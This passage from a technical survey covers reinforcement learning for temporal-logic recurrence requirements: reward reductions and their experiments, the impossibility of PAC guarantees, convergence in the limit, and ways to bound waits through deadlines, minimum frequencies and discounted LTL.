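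For designers who do not know C, N and F, Shao and Kwiatkowska propose |S|/p_min as an upper bound for C and F, and |S| for N, where |S| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest positive transition probability. These bounds do not hold in general. In a world with two states, an agent that leaves the waiting state with probability 0.01 per step needs 100 steps on average to leave, while |S| is 2. The bound |S|/p_min can also be far too low. Suppose the agent visits an accepting state at every toss of a fair coin and gets stuck after ten heads in a row. Modelling this takes 11 states, so |S|/p_min is 22, but the agent gets stuck after 2,046 tosses on average.

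Another step of the argument needs more support. To save memory, the algorithm learns one value for each combination of world state, automaton state and action, regardless of the counter. The convergence proof assumes these values are the returns with the counter at 0. But in a long successful run, almost all updates happen after the counter has reached K.

### Experiments with the discounted schemes

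The experiments with these schemes date from 2019 to 2023. They used small environments and stored a separate value for each action in each product state, so they do not show how the schemes behave with neural networks.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their method on two grids in which the robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. They used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. In the first task, the robot had to reach one of two kinds of safe final state without entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, the learned values were close to the true satisfaction probabilities, including values strictly between 0 and 1. The largest errors appeared next to unsafe states, where a run scores about 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise.

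In the second task, which is closer to a recurrence requirement, a robot in a nursery has to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger while avoiding a danger zone. If it wakes the baby, it has to notify an adult. The automaton for the task's formula has 47 states and the product has 940. The robot learned to go back and forth between the baby and the charger, and to take the shortest way to the adult when the baby was awake. Bozkurt and colleagues did not compare their method with others in either task.

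Shao and Kwiatkowska compared their method with those of Hahn's and Bozkurt's groups and with an earlier one by Hasanbeig and colleagues that has no guarantee of optimality. They repeated every experiment 100 times. They evaluated the learned policies with PRISM, a program that uses the test world's known transition probabilities to calculate how likely a policy is to satisfy the requirement. This probability is a better measure than the return, since a policy can have a high return and still be certain to fail.

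Their own method came in three versions, with the growing reward, with extra updates, or with both. The extra updates, like those used with reward machines, let the agent learn from each move for all the automaton states at once. The tasks were as follows:

- *Gate.* A tempting route passes through several accepting states and then ends in a dead end. The right route leads through a random gate, which lets the agent through with probability 0.8. The method with both features learned fastest, and Hasanbeig's method failed to converge to the best policy.
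- *Frozen lake.* On an 8 × 8 grid of slippery ice, the agent has to keep returning to one of two camps without falling into a hole. Both versions with extra updates found the best policy after about 150,000 steps. The three older methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million.
- *Office.* The agent may patrol forever between two places in a corridor, or write letters first and then alternate forever between the tea and its desk. It must never hit an obstacle. The time to reach the best policy was 96.8 seconds with only the growing reward, 70.2 with only the extra updates and 27.5 with both.

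The lake results are better evidence about the extra updates than about the reward, because the version with only the extra updates was still one of the two fastest. That version has K = 0, so its reward is the same as the two-factor scheme's.

All three tasks used U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. In the gate world, learning no longer led to the best policy when Shao and Kwiatkowska raised U to 0.5 or lowered γ to 0.9. Lowering U to 0.01 or raising γ to 0.995 did no harm. A designer who can compute the satisfaction probability can find suitable parameters by such trials, but in an unknown world there is no PRISM model to check the parameters against.

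### When a tiny error reverses the best policy

A learner cannot reliably avoid these parameters by estimating the transition probabilities from experience and then computing the best policy for the estimated world, because an arbitrarily small error in the estimate can make that policy useless.

Suppose a robot can go from room A to room B by a left lift or a right lift, and return to A by a safe staircase. The left lift breaks down once in a billion trips and traps the robot forever, while the right lift never breaks down. A robot that always takes the left lift has satisfaction probability 0, and one that always takes the right has satisfaction probability 1. If the estimated breakdown probabilities are wrong by one billionth and swap the two lifts, the computed policy fails with certainty. With discounted rewards, the same error would barely reduce the expected return, because a breakdown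 would usually happen after discounting had made the rewards negligible.

Alur and colleagues prove that this mismatch affects a wide class of methods. Their theorem covers reductions that may alter the world as well as the reward, for example by adding a random exit, provided that the learner can simulate the altered world by sampling from the original one. A reduction is *robust* if nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for the requirement. No such reduction to discounted rewards is robust for every reachability or safety requirement.

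### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

Reinforcement learning researchers often ask for a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee. In the version that Alur and colleagues use, the learner runs forever, and in each round it takes one step or returns to the starting state, then outputs its current best policy. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of these policies fall short of the best possible value by more than ε. N may depend on ε, δ, the number of states and actions, and the size of the specification, but not on the transition probabilities. Efficient algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

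No algorithm can have this guarantee for the recurrence requirement. The two lifts are enough to prove this, using three versions of the building. In version 0 neither lift ever breaks down, in version L the left lift breaks down with probability q per trip, and in version R the right lift does.

1. Any run that meets the requirement uses at least one lift infinitely often. In version L this cannot be the left lift, except with probability 0, and in version R it cannot be the right one. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in L and R therefore add up to at most 1, so in one of the two versions the policy succeeds with probability ½ or less. The best policy there succeeds with probability 1.
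2. Suppose an algorithm has the guarantee with some number N for ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.1. Run it for 2N + 1 steps in version 0. Each of the 2N + 1 policies it outputs is bad for L or bad for R, so more than N of them are bad for the same version. For at least one version, say L, the probability that this happens is at least ½.
3. Now choose q so small that a breakdown within 2N + 1 steps has probability below 0.01. In version L, the algorithm then almost always sees exactly what it would see in version 0. With probability at least 0.49, it outputs more than N bad policies, but the guarantee allows this with probability at most 0.1.

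The algorithm must fix N before the world is chosen, so the world can contain a fault too rare to show up in N samples. Alur and colleagues prove the corresponding impossibility for safety and reachability. They also report a concurrent result, by Yang, Littman and Carbin, that no PAC algorithm exists for any *non-finitary* LTL objective. An objective is non-finitary if no fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run meets it. The recurrence requirement is non-finitary, since after any number of steps a run may still meet it or violate it.

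### Knowledge that makes a bound possible

The proof depends on traps, states from which the agent can no longer reach some subgoal. If the agent can reach every subgoal from every state, it can choose all its actions at random and meet the requirement with probability 1 without learning anything, though it may be extremely slow. This works because each subgoal then has at least some fixed chance of being served within a certain number of steps, however often the agent has failed before.

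If there may be traps, a lower limit on the positive transition probabilities is enough. Suppose the designer knows that every possible outcome of an action has probability at least p_min. If the agent tries an action m times in the same state, it misses a given possible outcome with probability at most (1 − p_min)^m. A world with 100 states and 4 actions has at most 40,000 transitions. With p_min = 0.001, about 15,200 trials of each action in each state reveal all the possible transitions with probability at least 0.99. The total is about 6.1 million trials, not counting the steps needed to reach each state. With p_min = 0.000001, the total is about 6.1 billion.

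Once the learner knows which transitions are possible, it can find the accepting end components without error and only has to estimate the probability of reaching them. For a fixed set of possible transitions, the satisfaction probability of a positional policy on the product changes continuously with the transition probabilities, so good enough estimates give a nearly optimal policy. The jump from 1 to 0 happens only when a transition that seemed impossible turns out to be possible. Under Grand-Clément and Petrik's condition that all probabilities are fractions with denominator m, every positive probability is at least 1/m, which gives the lower bound the learner needs.

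Bozkurt and colleagues report that most methods that learn a model of the world detect end components and provide PAC bounds. They object that these methods must store the estimated transition probabilities, which takes a lot of memory and limits them to small worlds. Alur and colleagues observe that the known PAC guarantees for temporal logic assume knowledge of some properties of the transition probabilities.

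### Learning in the limit

Without such knowledge, an algorithm can still be guaranteed to *converge in the limit*, which Alur and colleagues define as the values of the policies it outputs approaching the best possible value with probability 1. In 2021 they knew of no algorithm that did this for all temporal logic requirements. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) later proved that one exists. The proof first shows that a learner can maximise limit-average rewards in the limit by solving a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. It then applies this result to the reward machines that reward the agent for staying in accepting components.

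The two-factor scheme allows a similar argument with a smaller product, because it needs no record of past transitions. In stage k, the learner sets γ_B = 1 − 1/k and γ = 1 − 1/k², so that both factors approach 1 and the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) = 1/k approaches 0. It then uses a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards to find a deterministic positional policy on the product whose score is within 1/k of the best, with error probability at most 1/k².

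There are only finitely many such policies. Let d be the difference between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. From some stage on, every policy's score is within d/4 of its satisfaction probability, and 1/k is below d/4. If such a stage succeeds, its policy has a satisfaction probability less than d below the best, so it must be one of the best. The error probabilities 1, ¼, ⅑, … have a finite sum, so the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. From some stage on, every stage's policy is then optimal.

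This is compatible with the impossibility of a PAC bound, because that stage depends on d and on the waiting times in the unknown world, so nobody can calculate in advance when it will come. A learner whose lift has made a million trips without a breakdown may already have an optimal policy, or it may switch to the stairs after the first breakdown many stages later. If the learner restarts the building for each new attempt, it loses one episode to that breakdown, whereas a robot that learns in a single run would be stuck in the lift.

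## How late and how rarely a subgoal may be served

An agent can meet the recurrence requirement with certainty and still be of little use. For the agent that visits B only on trips 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the long-run frequency of visits is 0. That agent visits B 20 times in its first million trips, and each wait is about twice as long as the one before.

### What finite memory adds

An agent needs unbounded memory to follow this doubling schedule. Suppose an agent with a deterministic policy and m memory states makes m trips in a row to A. Counting the return from the last trip, it has been at the hub m + 1 times, so it has been there at least twice with the same memory state. From then on it repeats what it did between those two visits and never enters B again. A deterministic policy with m memory states that meets the requirement therefore makes at most m − 1 trips in a row to the same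 room.

In *Finitary Fairness*, Alur and Henzinger (1998) consider schedulers that share a processor among several processes. They call a schedule bounded if there is some number k such that it never runs one process more than k times in a row, and they observe that every fair scheduler with finitely many states produces only bounded schedules. They add in a footnote that this can fail for randomized schedulers, since one that flips a fair coin at every step is fair with probability 1 but bounded with probability 0.

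When the policy or the world is random, finite memory still gives a weaker guarantee. Pair each state of the world with each memory state. The run eventually settles in a *recurrent class*, a set of pairs that the agent never leaves and in which it keeps returning to every pair. If the policy meets the requirement with probability 1, every such class includes a visit to B. Let N be the number of pairs in the class. From each pair, some path of at most N steps leads to B, so the agent has a positive probability of visiting B within N steps. Let δ be the smallest of these probabilities. The agent then fails to visit B in the next N steps with probability at most 1 − δ, and if it fails, the same bound applies again from wherever it is. Therefore

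probability of a wait longer than mN steps ≤ (1 − δ)ᵐ

The argument works for any N for which δ is positive. If the agent picks B with probability 0.01 on every trip, we can take N = 2 and δ = 0.01. The probability of waiting more than 200 steps is then at most 0.37, and the probability of waiting more than 2,000 steps is at most 0.00004. In the long run, the agent also spends at least a fraction δ/N of its steps in B, which is 1 in 200 here.

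Finite memory thus rules out the doubling schedule, but the designer still has no figure to rely on, because N and δ depend on the policy and on the unknown world. It also does not limit the longest wait in a run. If a fair coin decides each trip, the longest streak of trips to A in the first million trips is about 19 on average, and longer streaks occur as the run continues.

### Bounded waits without a known bound

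Alur and Henzinger propose a stronger condition, *finitary fairness*, which requires the waits in each run to have some bound but doesn't fix that bound in advance. Chatterjee and Fijalkow (2011), in *Finitary Languages*, define the version for a single Büchi condition. A run meets the *finitary Büchi condition* if, from some point on, the number of steps until the next visit to B always stays below some bound. A run that visits B every million steps meets this condition, but the doubling run does not.

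No finite automaton recognises this condition. If one did, another automaton could recognise the runs that visit both rooms infinitely often with unbounded waits. But any finite automaton that accepts a run also accepts one that ends by repeating a fixed loop forever. That loop would have to contain both rooms, so the waits would be bounded, a contradiction. The product construction therefore cannot be used for finitary conditions.

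In a random world the condition can also be too strong. Suppose the door to B has a one-in-ten chance of jamming on each attempt. If the agent keeps trying, it will with probability 1 meet longer and longer streaks of jams, so every policy satisfies the condition with probability 0. In a finite world without chance, the two conditions are equally achievable. *Infinite-state games with finitary conditions* (Chatterjee and Fijalkow, 2013) notes this for finite games against an opponent.

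### When another reward makes delay pay

Growing waits between visits to a subgoal are a serious risk when the agent earns more by doing something else. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* deals with tasks that combine rewards with such subgoals, using machines that have both rewards and accepting transitions. The agent must maximise its discounted reward among the policies most likely to make accepting transitions infinitely often.

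In one example, a robot patrols the four corner rooms of an office, and a dangling electrical wire blocks the short route between two of them. The robot can take the long route or try to fix the wire, but trying disables the robot with probability 1/5. With only a discounted reward for each round, taking that risk can give a higher expected return, as it did with the lift. When the designer also marks the end of a round as accepting, patrolling forever takes priority over the reward, and the robot learned to avoid the wire.

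However, such a task may have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent chooses a or b at each step, earns 1 for a and 0 for b, and must choose b infinitely often. Let J be the expected return of any policy that meets this requirement with probability 1. J is less than 1/(1 − γ), because only an agent that never chooses b earns that much. If the agent chooses a once before following the same policy, it still meets the requirement, and its expected return is 1 + γJ, which is greater than J. The agent can therefore improve on any acceptable policy by delaying it one step. With γ = 0.9, an agent that chooses a for n steps and b forever after earns 6.51 for n = 10, 9.95 for n = 50 and 9.9997 for n = 100, but no acceptable policy earns 10.

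*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* therefore aims for nearly optimal policies. The agent can maximise the reward until later rewards are negligible and then pursue the accepting transitions, or it can switch from one to the other with a small probability at each step. If γ = 0.99 and the designer accepts a loss of 0.01, the first method lets the agent ignore the requirement for 917 steps, after which it ignores the reward. The discounted reward depends almost entirely on the beginning of the run and the requirement only on the rest, so the agent can deal with them one after the other, even if the designer wanted the robot to visit B while earning rewards.

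With average rewards, an optimal policy can exist, but it serves the subgoal as rarely as the requirement allows. For example, the hub-world agent that earns 1 for each visit to A reaches its best average of ½ only if it visits B with frequency 0. *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) describes the same behaviour in games, where a player repeats a high-reward cycle for longer and longer between detours to the other states. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives the corresponding strategy for MDPs, which proceeds in rounds and combines a policy that maximises the average with one that heads for the required state.

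### Setting a deadline

A designer who cannot accept long waits can require the agent to enter each room within d steps of the start and again within d steps of each visit. This is a safety property, and an automaton can check it with one timer per room that counts the steps since the last visit. If a timer exceeds d, the automaton enters a failure state and stays there. In the hub world, the shortest deadline the agent can meet is d = 4, which it does by alternating between the rooms.

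A deadline also restores an optimal policy in the example with a and b. If the agent must choose b at least once in every ten steps, it does best by repeatedly choosing a nine times and then b once. With γ = 0.9, this earns a discounted sum of 9.41.

Timers can take a lot of memory because k rooms give up to dᵏ combinations of timer values, about ten trillion for ten rooms and d = 20, although many of these combinations cannot occur. Adding a single timer to the counter automaton and requiring each round to finish within r steps uses less memory. This needs only about kr states, or 200 for ten rooms and r = 20, and keeps every wait below 2r steps, but it rejects some runs that meet the individual deadlines in a different order.

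The designer also has to choose d. In *From Liveness to Promptness*, Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2007) point out that the right bound may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, or change when the system changes. They argue that designers who write "eventually" usually mean "within some bound", and they add an operator with that meaning to LTL. A system satisfies a formula with this operator if a single bound works for all its runs.

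Such formulas can be checked without knowing the bound by colouring every step of a run red or green, which divides the run into blocks of one colour. Both colours must recur forever, and each awaited event must happen within two blocks. The formula for this contains no number. If a controller with finitely many states can keep all the blocks finite, it can also keep their lengths bounded, which bounds the waits. By the usual measures of worst-case complexity, checking these formulas is no harder than checking ordinary LTL.

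In random worlds, neither a fixed nor an unknown bound is enough. With the door that jams on one attempt in ten, the agent will eventually miss any deadline, however long. The designer can then only set requirements on how often the agent visits B, or how often it is on time.

### Setting a minimum frequency

A *minimum frequency* requires, for example, that the agent spend at least a tenth of its steps in each room. The designer gives each subgoal its own limit-average reward, which is 1 for a step into that room and 0 otherwise, and sets a lower bound on each average.

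In the hub world, let x_A and x_B be the long-run fractions of steps into A and B. Every second step leads back to H, so x_A + x_B = ½, and the possible pairs (x_A, x_B) form the line segment from (½, 0) to (0, ½). Maximising a weighted sum of the two fractions again gives an endpoint, or a tie between all the pairs if the weights are equal. Maximising the smaller fraction instead gives ¼ for each.

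In larger worlds, a linear programme finds the possible frequencies. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, use a variable xₐ for the long-run frequency of each action a, where each action belongs to one state. If the agent can get from every state to every other, the main conditions are:

- the frequencies are non-negative and add up to 1;
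- for each state s, the sum of xₐ · P(s | a) over all actions equals the sum of xₐ over the actions available in s, so the agent enters s as often as it leaves;
- for each subgoal i, the sum of xₐ · rᵢ(a) is at least the required frequency vᵢ.

To maximise the smallest frequency, the designer replaces every vᵢ with a single variable z and maximises z. As with discounted shares, the agent then chooses actions in each state in proportion to their frequencies, which in the hub world means flipping a fair coin. For worlds where some moves are irreversible, Brázdil and colleagues add variables for the probability that the agent settles in each end component. The system can still be solved in polynomial time, but the designer has to know the transition probabilities.

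These constraints apply to expected averages, which can meet their limits even when individual runs neglect a subgoal. Brázdil and colleagues give the example of a file server that connects a user at 2,000 kB per second with 20% probability and at 20 kB per second with 80% probability. The expected speed is 416 kB per second, but no user gets that speed. Expected frequencies are just as misleading for an agent that flips a coin once and then stays in one room. A designer with a recurrence requirement therefore needs what Brázdil and colleagues call the *satisfaction objective*, which is to maximise the probability that all the averages in a single run reach their limits. If all the limits are positive, every run that reaches them also meets the recurrence requirement.

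The satisfaction objective is solvable in polynomial time too, but reaching the limits exactly may take infinite memory. Suppose a corridor connects A and B, and the agent can stay in either room indefinitely. The share of its time it spends in each room can approach ½, but the two shares can't both equal ½ if it crosses the corridor at regular intervals. They reach ½ only if it stays longer and longer between crossings, so the waits again grow without bound. An agent with no memory can still spend about 49.5% of its time in each room if it leaves a room with probability 0.01 per step and picks either room at random from the corridor. Brázdil and colleagues prove that randomised policies without memory can always come as close to the limits as the designer wants.

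Later work combines frequency requirements with temporal logic. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021) is about finding policies that satisfy an automaton's requirement and also keep the long-run distribution over states within given limits, called *steady-state constraints*. *MULTIGAIN 2.0* (2023) is a software tool that handles these constraints together with several average rewards and an LTL formula.

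A minimum frequency does not limit the waits between visits. If the agent visits room A n times and then room B n times, for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., each room has frequency ¼, but the waits grow without bound. A deadline of d steps, however, guarantees a frequency of at least 1/d. The table compares five ways of behaving in the hub world, all of which meet the recurrence requirement. The results for the coin hold with probability 1.

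| Behaviour | Each room at least a tenth of the time | Waits bounded | Deadline of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate | yes | yes | yes |
| Go to B on every 50th trip, otherwise to A | no | yes | no |
| Flip a fair coin on every trip | yes | no | no |
| Go n times to A, then n times to B, with n growing | yes | no | no |
| Go to B on trips 1, 2, 4, 8, …, otherwise to A | no | no | no |

*Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proposes a compromise that also works in random worlds. It evaluates a policy by the frequencies within n consecutive steps, starting from a randomly chosen moment. In any 20 steps of the hub world, the agent makes ten visits to rooms. With the fair coin, about one 20-step stretch in a thousand includes no visit to B. With the growing blocks, the share of stretches without a visit to B approaches one half,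 although the long-run frequencies are the same.

### Discounting the wait

Other temporal logics score a run by how long the agent takes. In *Discounting in LTL* (2014), formulas have values between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. A *discounting function* η decreases strictly towards 0, as 0.9ⁱ does. The discounted version of "eventually b" has the value η(i) if the agent's next visit to B is i steps away. Putting the ordinary "always" in front of it gives the lowest of these values over all moments of the run. If the agent alternates, B is never more than 3 steps away, so the whole formula has the value 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If the waits grow without bound, the value is 0.

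The discounting in this formula restarts at every moment, unlike in a discounted return, so a long wait lowers the value as much after a million steps as at the start. Requiring a value of at least 0.9³ in effect sets a deadline.

The designer must still choose carefully how to combine the subgoals. The ordinary "and" takes the lower of two values, but *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) also allows other operators, such as the average. With η(i) = 0.5ⁱ, an agent that only goes to A scores 0.5 for A and 0 for B, an average of 0.25, while an agent that alternates scores 0.125 for each. The average therefore favours neglecting B, as a weighted sum of rewards can, whereas "and" favours alternation.

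These logics came from the study of systems without probabilities. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), which proposes its own variant of "eventually", reports that nobody had yet developed algorithms for checking discounted LTL on probabilistic systems.

### When plain recurrence is the right requirement

Chatterjee and Fijalkow name two strengths of requirements without time limits. First, such requirements do not depend on how finely the model divides time. If a designer redraws the hub world so that every move takes ten small steps, alternation still meets the recurrence requirement, but a deadline of 4 steps can no longer be met and has to become 40. Second, they are simpler, because the time a component needs to respond may depend on its input in a complicated way, and the designer may only want to know that the response always comes.

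For some purposes, leaving out the bound also makes no difference. Alur and Henzinger proved that a program with finitely many states satisfies a temporal logic formula under finitary fairness exactly when it does under ordinary fairness. In other cases, having a bound matters even if its value is unknown. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that processes on a network without timing limits cannot be sure of reaching agreement if one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger showed that the processes can be sure of reaching agreement under finitary fairness, however many fail.

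Plain recurrence is easiest to justify when the agent gains nothing by delay and has finite memory, because its waits are then either bounded or very unlikely to be long. If another reward competes for the agent's time, even a loose minimum frequency helps. For example, if the agent that earns 1 for each visit to A must also spend at least one step in a thousand in B, it can reach the best possible average, 0.499, without memory, by choosing B at random on one trip in 500. If the competing reward is discounted, however, the agent still has an incentive to delay, because a long-run frequency does not depend on what happens in any finite initial period. The designer then needs a deadline.
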